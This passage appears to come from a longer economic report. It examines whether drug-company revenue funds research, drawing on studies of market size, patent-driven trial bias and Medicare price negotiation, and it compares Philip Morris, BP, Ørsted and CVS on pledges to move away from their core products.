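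They worked out how much people of each age spend on each type of drug. Then they held that pattern fixed and calculated how changes in the number and incomes of people of each age would alone have affected the size of each market. As the baby boomers grew older, the markets for drugs that young people use shrank, and those for drugs that middle-aged people use grew. The number of new drugs in each category moved in the same direction.

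A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. The potential market here means potential sales, with each age group's habits held constant. Acemoglu and Linn estimated from other data that actual sales also grow by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%, which would mean that the number of new drugs rises roughly in proportion to actual sales.

A later study with data from 14 countries found a much weaker response. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, counted only drugs with new active ingredients and used worldwide sales from 1997 to 2007. They used countries' populations, incomes and deaths from each type of disease to isolate changes in sales that new drugs had not caused. They found that a 10% larger expected market leads to about 2.3% more new drugs, or one more drug for roughly every $2.5 billion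 of additional revenue.

Dubois and colleagues suggested several reasons why the number of new drugs grows more slowly than sales. More companies enter a large market and push down one another's prices, some of them duplicate research, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Pfizer gave general support to the institute that two of the researchers belonged to, but a drug company would hardly have wished for a low estimate, because it implies that cutting prices would prevent few new drugs.

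Other estimates mostly lie between these or somewhat above them. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a review from the University of Southern California, concluded that a 10% fall in expected American revenue typically reduces innovation by between 2.5% and 15% in the long run. Much of the spread comes from researchers counting different things. Companies can start a clinical trial fairly easily when a market grows, but many trials fail, so the number of trials should respond more strongly than the number of approved drugs.

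The studies agree that revenue matters, and the timing suggests it matters mainly because companies expect it. Acemoglu and Linn found that drugs with new active ingredients responded most to the size of the market when they went on sale and five years later. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, so companies must have started the research 10 to 20 years before the sales they were aiming for, and those sales cannot have paid for it.

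Current income may still matter where outside money is expensive or hard to get. Dubois and colleagues note that in a perfect capital market, a company would fund any project it expected to be profitable, whatever its current income. In practice, investors know less than the company does and charge for the risk, so current income probably pays for some research that companies could not otherwise fund. An earlier study found that a 1% rise in drug prices was associated with a 0.58% rise in research spending. But high prices today also lead companies to expect high prices later, so the study cannot separate the effect of current income from the effect of expected prices.

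Drug companies' revenue never paid for all the research behind new drugs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, funds much of the basic science that companies build on. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that cutting the NIH's preclinical research by 10% would eventually lead to 4.5% fewer new drugs, according to Roll Call's *CBO finds health agency cuts would result in fewer new drugs* (2025).

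The agency's whole budget was about $46 billion, so that cut would save less than $4.6 billion a year. Worldwide drug sales were about $1.8 trillion in 2024, so a 10% fall would be about $180 billion a year. Dubois and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in expected sales would lead to only 2.3% fewer new drugs. The two estimates come from different methods, and public research would produce few medicines if no company paid for trials. Still, the difference is large enough that public money probably contributes much more to drug development per dollar than extra revenue for drug companies does.

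### Which patients the research serves

Companies could respond to revenue and still develop the wrong drugs. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, studied why there are many more drugs for late-stage cancer than for early-stage cancer. To win approval, a cancer drug usually has to extend patients' lives. This can become clear within a few years in people with advanced cancer, but may take more than a decade in people with early cancer.

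A drug's 20-year patent keeps running during the trial. If a company files the patent 2 years before a 3-year trial, it has 15 years of protection left when the drug goes on sale. If the trial takes 14 years, it has only 4 left, even if the drug does patients far more good. Impatient managers would also prefer the short trial, but the lost protection gives even a perfectly patient company a reason to avoid the long one.

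Long trials may not be what discourages companies from developing drugs for early cancers. Early cancers may be biologically harder to treat, or patients may most want drugs for the deadliest ones. Blood cancers provide a test, because regulators often accept a measurement of blood cells as evidence that a drug for leukaemia or lymphoma works, so trials can be short even when patients live a long time. If trial length is what discourages companies, patients with the less deadly blood cancers should have gained more than patients with other cancers of similar severity. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs* (2015) reports that they did between 1973 and 2003.

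Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, according to The ASCO Post. The estimate assumes that research would have worked as well against the other cancers as it did against blood cancers, which nobody can check. The existence of the bias is better established than its size. Regulators could reduce it by accepting other early measurements, and governments could subsidise the long trials.

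Commercial incentives also favour some diseases over others. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of cancer drugs, cites a count of 4,006 randomised trials of such drugs in 2017, about half of all drug trials that year, and suggests that high returns may have drawn research away from other diseases. A literature review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Supply is elastic, installment #6437* (2025) found that companies respond to a market's potential revenue, not just to its number of patients. Malaria is the standard example of a disease with many patients who can pay little.

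### Research and payouts to shareholders

In July 2021, the Democratic majority on the US House Oversight Committee reported that 14 large drug companies had spent $577 billion on dividends and share buybacks from 2016 to 2020, compared with $521 billion on research and development. Critics of the industry still use this comparison.

PhRMA, the industry's trade group, has long responded to such criticism by saying that its members put about a fifth of their revenue into research, a larger share than in almost any other industry. The industry's defenders add that shareholders can invest their dividends in young biotechnology companies, where many new drugs begin. Nobody can say how much of the $577 billion was invested this way.

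Companies pay for research before they calculate their profit, so the payouts came on top of the $521 billion spent on research. The companies could therefore have absorbed much lower prices without cutting any research, but it is less clear that they would have. A company that picks research projects by their expected return will drop the ones that no longer look profitable, however much cash it has. The committee's figures are strong evidence that companies don't need high prices to fund research, but weak evidence that cutting prices would leave research unchanged.

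### Medicare starts negotiating prices

The US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 provides a recent test. It lets Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older people, negotiate the prices of some drugs that cost it more than $200 million a year. Small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, become eligible seven years after approval and biologics after eleven, and the new price applies about two years later. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. Until then, negotiation had reduced companies' expected earnings but not their current ones, so any early effect on research must have come through expectations.

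The industry described the Inflation Reduction Act differently to different audiences. PhRMA argued in court that Congress had cut spending "even at the cost of drastically slowing innovation". In late 2024 AstraZeneca's finance chief told investors that the effect on the company would be "manageable", and Sanofi's chief executive expected no meaningful impact on its products. *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions* (Frank and Graham, 2025) quotes these statements and tests which account is more accurate.

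Frank and Graham used large drug companies' accounts from 2017 to 2024 to compare those that relied heavily on Medicare in 2019 with those that relied on it less. The companies that relied heavily on Medicare raised research spending by more than the others, when they should have raised it by less if the law discouraged research. The difference was statistically significant for spending itself, but not for spending as a share of revenue. Frank and Graham received funding from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that campaigns for lower drug prices. Their method is limited because some of these companies had enormous sales of new drugs, and may have raised spending regardless of the law.

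The evidence from clinical trials is less reassuring. In *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act*, Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025) found that the monthly number of company-funded trials of cancer drugs already on the market fell after the law passed, by 45.3% for small molecules and 32.5% for biologics. All three work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund.

The end of the pandemic and higher interest rates may have contributed to both declines, so the difference between them is the better measure of the law's effect. Small molecules, which face negotiation four years earlier than biologics, lost 4.5 more trials a month, about a fifth of their earlier rate. The National Pharmaceutical Council's earlier work found a decline in industry-funded trials of approved drugs but not in government-funded ones, according to its June update, *Do Early Signals Persist*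 (2026). The decline continued in trials that started up to June 2025, according to Becaris Publishing's *Updated National Pharmaceutical Council analysis finds sustained decline*.

A study by So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University, published in January 2026, looked at trials of all kinds and found no clear fall in new trials across the industry. Companies whose drugs Medicare had chosen for negotiation started fewer, but other companies made up the difference. Kang told Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* that the affected companies reacted before they had lost any money because selection had removed the uncertainty from their forecasts.

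These findings are compatible. Suppose a company begins testing a pill against a second type of cancer five years after the pill went on sale. If the trial and approval take four years, the new use will be approved just as the negotiated price takes effect. The company has good reason to cancel that trial but little reason to cancel research on new drugs. Total spending can therefore hold steady or rise while patients lose some further uses of old drugs.

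Forecasts of how many new drugs will be lost in the long run vary widely. *Models attempting to quantify the relationship between drug development and financial return*, a 2025 commentary, lists estimates from 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years to 139 over 10 years. In *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, the think tank FREOPP estimated that negotiation of the first ten drugs alone would lead to a loss of 0.62 new drugs and savings of $18.6 billion through 2033. Cogan, Heil and Mulligan (2025), writing for the Hoover Institution, argued that the savings will be small compared with the cost of lost innovation. They expect companies to launch new drugs at higher prices, which would cancel more than half of Medicare's savings.

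There is also evidence that companies have already profited from a drug by the time Medicare negotiates its price. *IRA price reductions to have little impact on future innovation, analysis finds* (Myshko, 2026) reports an estimate that negotiated drugs had already earned 2.3 to 4.4 times average development costs and normal returns. Companies must also recover the cost of failed drugs, which such averages include only if analysts add it. But negotiated drugs supply only about 10% of their makers' revenue, so the companies are unlikely to run short of cash for research.

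### BioNTech's pandemic windfall

The German drugmaker BioNTech is a rare example of a company spending a windfall on its original purpose. The physicians Uğur Şahin and Özlem Türeci helped found it in 2008 to develop cancer treatments tailored to each patient. It had no approved drug when it developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer in 2020, using mRNA, the genetic instructions that tell cells which proteins to make.

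| | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €0.1 billion | −€0.2 billion | €0.2 billion |
| 2021 | €19.0 billion | €10.3 billion | €0.9 billion |
| 2022 | €17.3 billion | €9.4 billion | €1.5 billion |
| 2023 | €3.8 billion | €0.9 billion | €1.8 billion |
| 2024 | €2.8 billion | −€0.7 billion | €2.3 billion |

BioNTech's research spending rose about tenfold in five years and kept rising after vaccine revenue collapsed. Some of the spending went on vaccines, but by 2024 most went on cancer. The company also spent more than €1.5 billion buying back shares. It saved most of the money and still had €17.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2024, enough for more than seven years of research at that year's rate.

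The vaccine money did matter to BioNTech's research. Before the pandemic the company relied on investors' money and payments from partners, and neither would have supported more than €2 billion a year of cancer research. It gave up nothing by going back to cancer, because it had no second business to spend the windfall on and demand for the vaccine was falling whatever it did.

BioNTech's research has changed, though. Its largest bet is now pumitamig, an antibody from Biotheus, a Chinese company that BioNTech bought in early 2025 for $800 million up front. That June, Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to pay $3.5 billion in guaranteed instalments to share the drug's development and profits. At the end of 2025, the personalised mRNA vaccines that the founders set out to make were still in mid-stage trials, and BioNTech had yet to bring a cancer drug to market.

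### Gilead and the cure that ended its own sales

Gilead, a Californian company known for HIV drugs, entered the hepatitis C market by buying a small company called Pharmasset for about $11 billion. The drug it acquired, Sovaldi, cured most patients in 12 weeks, and Gilead launched it in December 2013 at $84,000 a course. From 2014 to 2018 its hepatitis C drugs brought in about $59 billion. But cured patients needed no more treatment, and competitors soon offered cheaper drugs. Annual sales fell from $19.1 billion in 2015 to $3.7 billion in 2018.

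At the peak, most of the money went to shareholders. From 2014 to 2016, Gilead spent about $26 billion buying back its own shares and about $11 billion on research and development. It then moved into cancer treatment by buying Kite Pharma for $11.9 billion in 2017, and Forty Seven for $4.9 billion and Immunomedics for $21 billion in 2020.

Hepatitis C profits did not pay for all of this. Gilead borrowed for the larger purchases, and by 2020 it was earning far more from HIV. The Kite purchase is the one most clearly connected to hepatitis C profits, because Gilead had $32 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2016, much of it from hepatitis C.

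The results have been modest for $38 billion. Gilead's cancer drugs brought in $3.3 billion in 2024, or 11% of its product sales, while its HIV drugs brought in $19.6 billion. Gilead stopped developing Forty Seven's main drug for blood cancers, and between 2022 and 2024 it wrote down the research it had acquired with Immunomedics by nearly $7 billion. Patients did gain from the purchases, since Kite's treatment and Immunomedics' drug Trodelvy both extend some people's lives. But Trodelvy was already approved when Gilead agreed to buy Immunomedics, and Kite's treatment was close to approval when Gilead bought Kite, so a good part of the $38 billion paid for research that others had already funded.

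Gilead's experience also gives companies a reason to prefer research on long-term treatments over cures. In 2018 analysts at Goldman Sachs pointed to its falling hepatitis C sales when they asked whether curing patients was a sustainable business model. Drugs that patients take for life, such as Gilead's HIV drugs, keep bringing in revenue until their patents expire.

### Purdue's opioids and a public purpose

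A court settlement imposed a purpose on Purdue Pharma. The company launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and marketed it as less addictive than it was. It pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and again in 2020. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, took more than $10 billion out of the company between 2008 and 2017, almost half of it to pay taxes.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement in 2024 because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits without the consent of everyone suing them. A judge approved a replacement in November 2025, under which the family will pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue will pay about $900 million. Most of this money will go to states, local governments and other creditors, largely for treating and preventing addiction.

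The plan, which was due to take effect in spring 2026, ends the Sacklers' ownership and transfers the business to Knoa Pharma, a new company that an independent foundation will own. Knoa's stated purpose is to help address the opioid crisis, including by supplying addiction and overdose treatments at little or no profit. It will also keep selling OxyContin and other opioids under marketing restrictions, so its public purpose depends partly on revenue from the drug that helped cause the crisis.

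In 2020, 25 state attorneys general objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that governments should not have a stake in selling OxyContin. Supporters could reply that the alternatives were worse, because a private buyer would have wanted to sell more opioids, and closing the company would have left less money for victims and interrupted supplies to patients in severe pain. They may well be right, but Knoa will have to choose between protecting its income and discouraging prescriptions, and it will have more money for its good works if it protects its income.

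### Who chooses the direction

Higher revenue leads drug companies to do more research, mostly because they expect to earn more in future, though research probably grows by a smaller percentage than revenue. Past profits seem to matter most for a company like BioNTech, which could not have raised as much from investors. For a large company that already pays its shareholders more than it spends on research, another dollar of profit probably adds little research unless it changes how much the company expects to earn from its next drug.

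Managers choose the projects, but other people shape their options. Patent law favours short trials, insurers decide which treatments to pay for, and a company's existing sales staff make it cheaper to stay with the same diseases. Owners can sometimes override these pressures. Two brothers, Thomas and Andreas Strüngmann, control more than 40% of BioNTech and backed its cancer research long before it had any revenue, and a foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. At most large drug companies no single owner has that much power, and a general promise to fund research leaves managers free to pick the most profitable diseases.

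## What happened when tobacco and oil companies promised to leave their main product?

Drug companies have to replace their main products because patents expire, but tobacco and oil companies can go on selling theirs for as long as people buy them. Philip Morris International, BP and the Danish energy company Ørsted nevertheless promised to move away from these products, and gave figures and dates that outsiders can check. Ørsted completed the move, Philip Morris completed part of it, and BP abandoned its plan. The American pharmacy chain CVS made a smaller promise, to stop selling tobacco in its shops, and kept it within months.

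### Philip Morris and its targets for 2025

Philip Morris International sells Marlboro and other cigarettes outside the United States. In November 2016 its chief executive, André Calantzopoulos, said that it could eventually stop selling cigarettes, according to Reuters' *Philip Morris CEO Sketches a Future Where the Company Doesn’t Sell Cigarettes* (2016). But two months earlier he had told investors that his priorities were to keep leading the cigarette market and to have new products "ultimately replace" cigarettes, according to BMJ's *Is Philip Morris’ claim it wants to phase out conventional cigarettes credible?* (2016).

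The most important of these products is IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris also sells e-cigarettes and ZYN nicotine pouches, which it acquired when it bought Swedish Match in 2022. It calls them all "smoke-free".

In 2020 Philip Morris International set targets for how many cigarettes and smoke-free products it would ship in 2025. The next year it raised its target for smoke-free products' share of revenue from 38–42% to more than 50% (Philip Morris International, 2021).

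| | Target for 2025 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free share of revenue | More than 50% | 41.5% |
| Cigarettes shipped | Fewer than 550 billion | 607 billion |
| Smoke-free units shipped | More than 250 billion | 179 billion |

Philip Morris International missed all three of its targets, although the 41.5% of revenue it earned from smoke-free products would have met the revenue target it had before 2021. In April 2026 the company announced that it had completed its plan for 2025 (Philip Morris International, 2026). The announcement includes the 41.5% figure but not the target of more than 50%.

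A company can miss an ambitious target and still make a lot of progress. Smoke-free products supplied only 3.3% of Philip Morris International's revenue in 2016, according to the company's slides (Philip Morris International, 2023), and few companies of its size have changed what they sell so quickly. Part of the change came from buying Swedish Match.

The number of cigarettes matters more for health, and the record on that is worse. Philip Morris shipped 812.9 billion cigarettes in 2016 (Philip Morris International, 2017) and 25% fewer in 2025. But its shipments were already falling in 2016. *Analysis of Philip Morris International’s ‘aspirational’ target for its 2025 cigarette shipments* (Mehegan, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the company would have had to change to meet its target of 550 billion. It fitted three statistical models to the company's quarterly shipments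 from 2012 to 2019 and extended each one to 2025. The models predicted 549, 508 and 510 billion cigarettes, so the company could have met the target by carrying on as before, though only barely according to the first model.

Instead, the decline in Philip Morris's shipments almost stopped. When fitted to shipments from 2020 to 2023, the same models predicted that the company would ship between 616 and 623 billion cigarettes in 2025, slightly more than it did. Cigarette sales also began to fall more slowly worldwide, so the change was not unique to Philip Morris. But from 2020 to 2022 its sales fell by less than 1% a year, while those of its largest competitor, British American Tobacco, fell by about 3% a year.

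### Cigarettes still bring in most of the profit

Philip Morris has earned more while selling fewer cigarettes. Its adjusted profit per share rose from $4.48 in 2016 to $7.54 in 2025. In 2025 it shipped 1.5% fewer cigarettes than the year before, but revenue from cigarettes and other smoked tobacco rose 2.5% because it raised prices (Philip Morris International, 2026). These products brought in $23.8 billion, down from about $26 billion in 2016, and supplied 57% of gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of making the products.

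Philip Morris's smoke-free products have a gross margin of about 69%, compared with about 66% for its cigarettes. Each dollar of revenue that moves from cigarettes to IQOS or ZYN therefore earns the company slightly more, before marketing and research costs. This gives Philip Morris a commercial reason to replace cigarettes, which makes its promise to do so more believable but less of a sacrifice.

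Philip Morris has little reason to leave cigarettes quickly, however. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from cigarettes and other burned tobacco grew by 6.4% and its revenue from smoke-free products by 4.1%, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*. The smoke-free share must therefore have slipped slightly over the year. Operating profit rose by 14%, according to El Plural's *Philip Morris supera los 11.400 millones en ingresos* (2026).

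The company's next target is to get more than two thirds of its revenue from smoke-free products in 2030 (Philip Morris International, 2023). If total revenue grows by 7% a year, the middle of the range the company expects until 2028, it would be about $57 billion in 2030, and smoke-free products would have to bring in $38 billion. Smoke-free revenue would need to grow by almost 18% a year, up from 15% in 2025, and cigarette revenue would have to fall by a total of 20% instead of rising. Because the target is only a share of revenue, the company could also meet it without selling fewer cigarettes if it sold even more smoke-free products.

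Mehegan and colleagues note that Philip Morris has argued it needs money from cigarettes to pay for its move to smoke-free products. The company has invested more than $16 billion in those products since 2008, but its dividend now costs about $9 billion a year, so two years of dividends exceed seventeen years of that investment. Cigarette profits did fund the new products, but the company could have funded them with far less.

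### One nicotine product for another

Critics object that Philip Morris is replacing one addictive product with another. STOP, a group that campaigns against the tobacco industry, argues in *Big Tobacco's Script for 2026* that tobacco companies need new products to keep people hooked because they would lose their profits if people gave up nicotine altogether. The paper *Philip Morris International's Formula 1 Sponsorship-Linked Marketing* argues that companies market these products in ways that attract new users, discourage people from quitting, and encourage smokers to use them where they cannot smoke.

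Philip Morris replies that its smoke-free products are "not risk-free" but are much better than continuing to smoke, and that they are for adults who would otherwise smoke. The FDA has authorised the sale of versions of IQOS and ZYN. It has let the company advertise that switching completely to IQOS reduces exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that IQOS reduces the risk of disease.

The company's reply is fairly persuasive for a smoker who switches completely. In Japan, heated tobacco passed half of all nicotine sales in December 2025, and cigarette sales have fallen much faster there since IQOS arrived. But in 2021 Philip Morris estimated that 12.7 million of the more than 17 million IQOS users had stopped smoking, so about a quarter still smoked. The argument also doesn't apply to people who never smoked and start with a pouch.

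Philip Morris promised to stop selling cigarettes, but it never promised to stop depending on nicotine. Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI’s 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk ‘smoke-free world’ rhetoric*, argue that its 2025 results cast doubt on whether it is keeping its promise about cigarettes. The company had also tried to earn money outside nicotine. In 2021 it set a target of at least $1 billion in revenue from such products by 2025, and bought Vectura, a British maker of medical inhalers, for about £1 billion. Some researchers and health charities refused to work with Vectura because a cigarette maker owned it. In 2024 Philip Morris agreed to sell Vectura for £150 million, plus possible later payments.

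### BP goes beyond petroleum and back

BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in 2000, soon after taking over two American oil companies. The slogan included no measurable commitment. In 2005 BP promised to invest $8 billion in low-carbon energy over ten years, and it invested about that much. But in 2005 alone it invested about $14 billion in total, mostly in oil and gas, and it closed its solar business in 2011.

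In August 2020 BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised that the company would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019 and would raise its low-carbon investment to $5 billion a year. The oil price had collapsed that spring because of the pandemic, so giving up oil looked cheaper than it had for years. BP halved its dividend on the day it announced the plan.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then pushed up energy prices, and BP made a record profit of $27.7 billion. When it reported that profit in February 2023, it also reduced the planned cut from 40% to 25%. This is the replacement effect again, since BP would have had to give up more to replace oil as it became more profitable.

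In February 2025 BP abandoned the cut altogether. Looney had resigned in 2023 over undisclosed relationships with colleagues, and his successor, Murray Auchincloss, called the change "a radical shift", according to Fox Business' *BP to boost oil and gas spending by $10B*. BP now aimed to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, counting gas by its energy content. It had produced 2.36 million in 2024, only about a tenth less than in 2019. The new target left little room for growth from the 2024 level, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025).

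BP cut its planned investment in renewable energy by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and raised spending on oil and gas to $10 billion a year. Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from investors. BP's shares had done worse than those of Shell and Exxon, and Elliott, an American fund known for buying stakes in companies and demanding changes, had bought about 5% of BP.

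Elliott probably made the reversal faster and larger, but BP had already begun it by weakening its target two years before. Auchincloss said that BP was moving money to its "highest-returning businesses", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *bp sets new course, plans 75% group capex allocation*. BP already knew about the difference in returns when it made the promise. In 2020 it told investors to expect returns of about 8–10% from renewable power. If new oil projects earn 16%, a year's investment of $5 billion earns about $450 million annually in renewables and $800 million in oil.

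Auchincloss also said that BP had gone "too far, too fast", Riviera reported. BP could fairly argue that demand for oil had not fallen as it expected, so other producers would have sold much of the oil that it didn't. But any oil company can make that argument, and BP could have made it in 2020.

BP made its largest withdrawal from oil because of the war in Ukraine, not because of its climate target. Three days after Russia invaded, and under pressure from the British government, BP said it would give up its stake of almost 20% in the Russian oil company Rosneft. It wrote off about $24 billion. The stake had supplied nearly a third of BP's output, but BP had not counted that output in its 2020 plan.

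The reversal has not solved BP's problems. Auchincloss left in December 2025, and the board chose Meg O'Neill, who ran the Australian oil and gas company Woodside, as the next chief executive. Early in 2026 BP said it expected to write down the value of its assets by $4–5 billion, mostly in low-carbon energy, and it stopped buying back shares to reduce its debt. It had already sold its American onshore wind farms.

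### How Ørsted left oil, gas and coal

Ørsted used to be called DONG Energy, short for Danish Oil and Natural Gas. After a merger in 2006 it also owned most of Denmark's large power stations, many of which burned coal. Around 2009 it produced 85% of its heat and electricity from fossil fuels, and it announced that it would produce 85% from renewable energy by 2040. It reached that target in 2019.

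Oil and gas fields still supplied more than half of DONG Energy's operating profit before depreciation in 2015. But oil prices had crashed, and that year the company had to write down the value of its fields heavily. In 2017 it sold them to the chemicals company Ineos for up to $1.3 billion and changed its name to Ørsted. The sale ended the company's dependence on the fields, but Ineos kept them running.

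Ørsted also promised in 2017 to stop burning coal by 2023. In 2022, when Russian gas became scarce, the Danish government ordered it to keep some of its coal and oil units running until the middle of 2024, so Ørsted did not close its last coal-fired power station until that August. It had already replaced almost all of its coal, mostly with wood pellets and other biomass. Critics dispute how much burning wood helps the climate.

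Subsidies made Ørsted's move into offshore wind possible. Wind farms at sea cost far more than other power stations then, and Ørsted built them because governments promised to pay for the electricity. For Hornsea One, off the English coast, Britain guaranteed £140 per megawatt-hour in 2012 prices for 15 years, roughly three times the market price when Ørsted decided to build it. Ørsted's skill also mattered. It became the world's largest developer of offshore wind and helped bring down the cost. But the guaranteed price meant that Ørsted could pursue its mission without giving up profit.

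The Danish state has owned a majority of the company throughout, which protected it from investors like Elliott. But when DONG ran short of money in 2013, the government brought in Goldman Sachs and two pension funds instead of supplying all the cash itself. Selling a stake to Goldman was so unpopular that one party left the governing coalition.

Ørsted's wind business became much less profitable after interest rates and construction costs rose. The company lost 20.2 billion kroner (about $3 billion) in 2023, when it cancelled two wind farms off New Jersey. It stopped paying dividends, made almost no profit in 2024 because of more write-downs, and reduced its plans for new wind farms. In August 2025 the US government ordered it to stop work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. A judge let work resume a month later, but the government halted it again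 in December, along with another Ørsted project. Ørsted went back to court in early 2026 to restart both.

To pay for all this, Ørsted raised 60 billion kroner from shareholders in 2025, about half of it from the Danish state. BP had responded to lower returns from renewables by going back to oil. Ørsted could not easily do that, because it had sold its fields and closed its coal-fired power stations. It cut jobs and sold stakes in wind farms instead.

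### CVS stops selling cigarettes

In February 2014 CVS announced it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 pharmacies by October. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said selling tobacco was inconsistent with the company's purpose of helping people be healthier. CVS stopped in September, a month early, and changed its name to CVS Health.

CVS estimated that it would lose about $2 billion a year in sales by no longer selling tobacco, or 1.6% of its 2013 revenue of $126.8 billion. The estimate included other things smokers bought on the same visit. CVS expected to lose about 17 cents of profit per share, or roughly 4%. Its total revenue still rose 10% in 2014, because most of it came from prescriptions and from managing drug benefits for employers and insurers.

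Those customers gave CVS another reason to stop. It wanted hospitals and insurers to treat it as a health care company, and selling cigarettes made that harder. Its benefits business soon offered clients a plan that would charge patients up to $15 more per prescription at some pharmacies that sold tobacco, which put those competitors at a disadvantage.

Still, CVS gave up money it could have kept. No national law required it to stop selling cigarettes, and its main rivals, Walgreens and Rite Aid, went on selling them for years. The decision also seems to have reduced smoking. In a 2017 study, researchers who mostly worked for CVS found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely than others to stop buying them altogether, though most smokers bought their cigarettes elsewhere.

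### Why some left and others didn't

| | Profit from the substitute | Owner | What the law did | Size of the old source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | Slightly higher margin than cigarettes | Many shareholders | Taxed cigarettes and restricted their marketing | About 97% of revenue in 2016 |
| BP | Lower returns than oil | Many shareholders | Did not limit BP's output | Nearly all profit in 2019 |
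| Ørsted | High while governments guaranteed prices | Danish state (majority) | Subsidised wind, but delayed the end of coal | More than half of operating profit in 2015 |
| CVS | No direct substitute | Many shareholders | Banned tobacco in pharmacies in a few cities | 1.6% of revenue in 2013 |

How much a company could earn from a substitute best explains these results. Ørsted could earn more from wind than from its declining oil and gas fields, and it left oil and gas. Philip Morris earns good money from both its old and new products, and it is keeping both. BP could earn more from oil, and it stayed in oil. CVS had no substitute for tobacco, but it had so little to lose that it didn't need one. Four companies are too few to separate four possible explanations. A company that gave up most of its profit without a good replacement would contradict this account, but none of these four did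 so.

State ownership alone was not enough to make a company leave oil. The Norwegian state owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor, which also invested in offshore wind but has kept its oil and gas. In February 2025, Equinor halved its planned spending on renewables. Public ownership may have helped Ørsted survive its losses more than it helped the company leave oil.

No law forced any of the companies to leave its main product. Governments had more influence when they changed what was profitable, as Britain did by guaranteeing the price of wind power. Tobacco taxes have probably reduced smoking, but they have not stopped Philip Morris from raising its own prices and earning more from each cigarette.

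Ørsted, like Intel and Netflix, left its old business while that business was shrinking and a replacement was growing in-house. BP had neither advantage after 2022, since oil had recovered and its renewables were earning little.

Numerical targets made it easy to see which companies had kept their promises, but did not force them to do so. BP changed its target twice in five years, and its shareholders mostly wanted the changes. Ørsted's promise was hard to reverse because the company sold its oil fields, and no later chief executive could undo the sale by announcing a new strategy.

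## When a first product is meant to pay for a later mission, does the money arrive?

A company that promises to spend the proceeds of its first product on a larger mission doesn't have to give up a source of revenue, as BP or Philip Morris would have. But the money reaches the mission only after suppliers, lenders, shareholders and anyone else with a claim on it have been paid. Economists have studied this kind of cross-subsidy mostly in nonprofits, which often run profitable activities to pay for unprofitable ones.

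### How nonprofits pay for what they value

In *How nonprofits grow*, James (1982) modelled the choices of managers of schools, hospitals and museums. The managers value some activities for their own sake and try to do as much of them as they can. The organisation as a whole has to break even, and it can't force anybody to give it money. So the managers also take on activities that give them no satisfaction and use the profit to subsidise the ones they care about.

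Suppose a museum runs a shop to pay for restoring paintings. Selling x crates of souvenirs brings in 20x and costs x², because each extra crate is harder to sell. Restoring a painting costs 1. Managers who care only about paintings will sell 10 crates, because an eleventh would reduce the profit. That leaves a profit of 100, which pays for restoring 100 paintings.

Managers usually have feelings about the shop too. Some find it vulgar and would restore 4 fewer paintings to avoid selling one more crate, while others enjoy running a growing business and would restore 10 fewer to sell one more crate.

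| Managers' view of the shop | Crates sold | Paintings restored |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike it | 8 | 96 |
| Don't care | 10 | 100 |
| Enjoy it | 15 | 75 |

The managers who enjoy the shop run the biggest shop and restore the fewest paintings, though the museum breaks even in every row. This closely matches mission drift. Someone who saw only the shop's sales would think the museum had more money than ever for paintings.

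The subsidy also changes by a larger percentage than the price of what the shop sells. If the price falls from 20 to 10, managers who care only about paintings sell 5 crates and restore 25 paintings, a quarter as many as before. If it rises to 30, they restore 225 paintings.

If each extra painting matters a little less than the last, managers who dislike the shop will sell fewer souvenirs after a large donation, because they need the money less. So the organisation in the model would give up a profitable revenue source because it had enough money. A company with shareholders never reaches that point, since its owners can always use more profit. It also has no break-even constraint requiring it to spend its surplus on the mission, because it can pay the money out as dividends.

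Weisbrod (2004), in *Pitfall$ of Profit$*, doubted that commercial activities were good even for the nonprofits themselves, and urged nonprofits to abandon them. One of his cases was the YMCA, the largest American nonprofit by earned income, with revenue of $4.1 billion in 2001. Many of its branches had pools and well-equipped gyms, and critics attacked its growing presence in wealthy areas. Private health clubs sued some branches for unfair competition.

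### What is left after keeping up with rivals

A company also has to pay to keep up with its rivals before it has money left for its mission. Suppose it has revenue of 100 a year and running costs of 85, and wants to spend 5 on its mission.

| | Rivals force 10 of reinvestment | Rivals force 20 of reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Running costs | 85 | 85 |
| Left for the mission | 5 | −5 |
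| Needed from investors to spend 5 on the mission | 0 | 10 |

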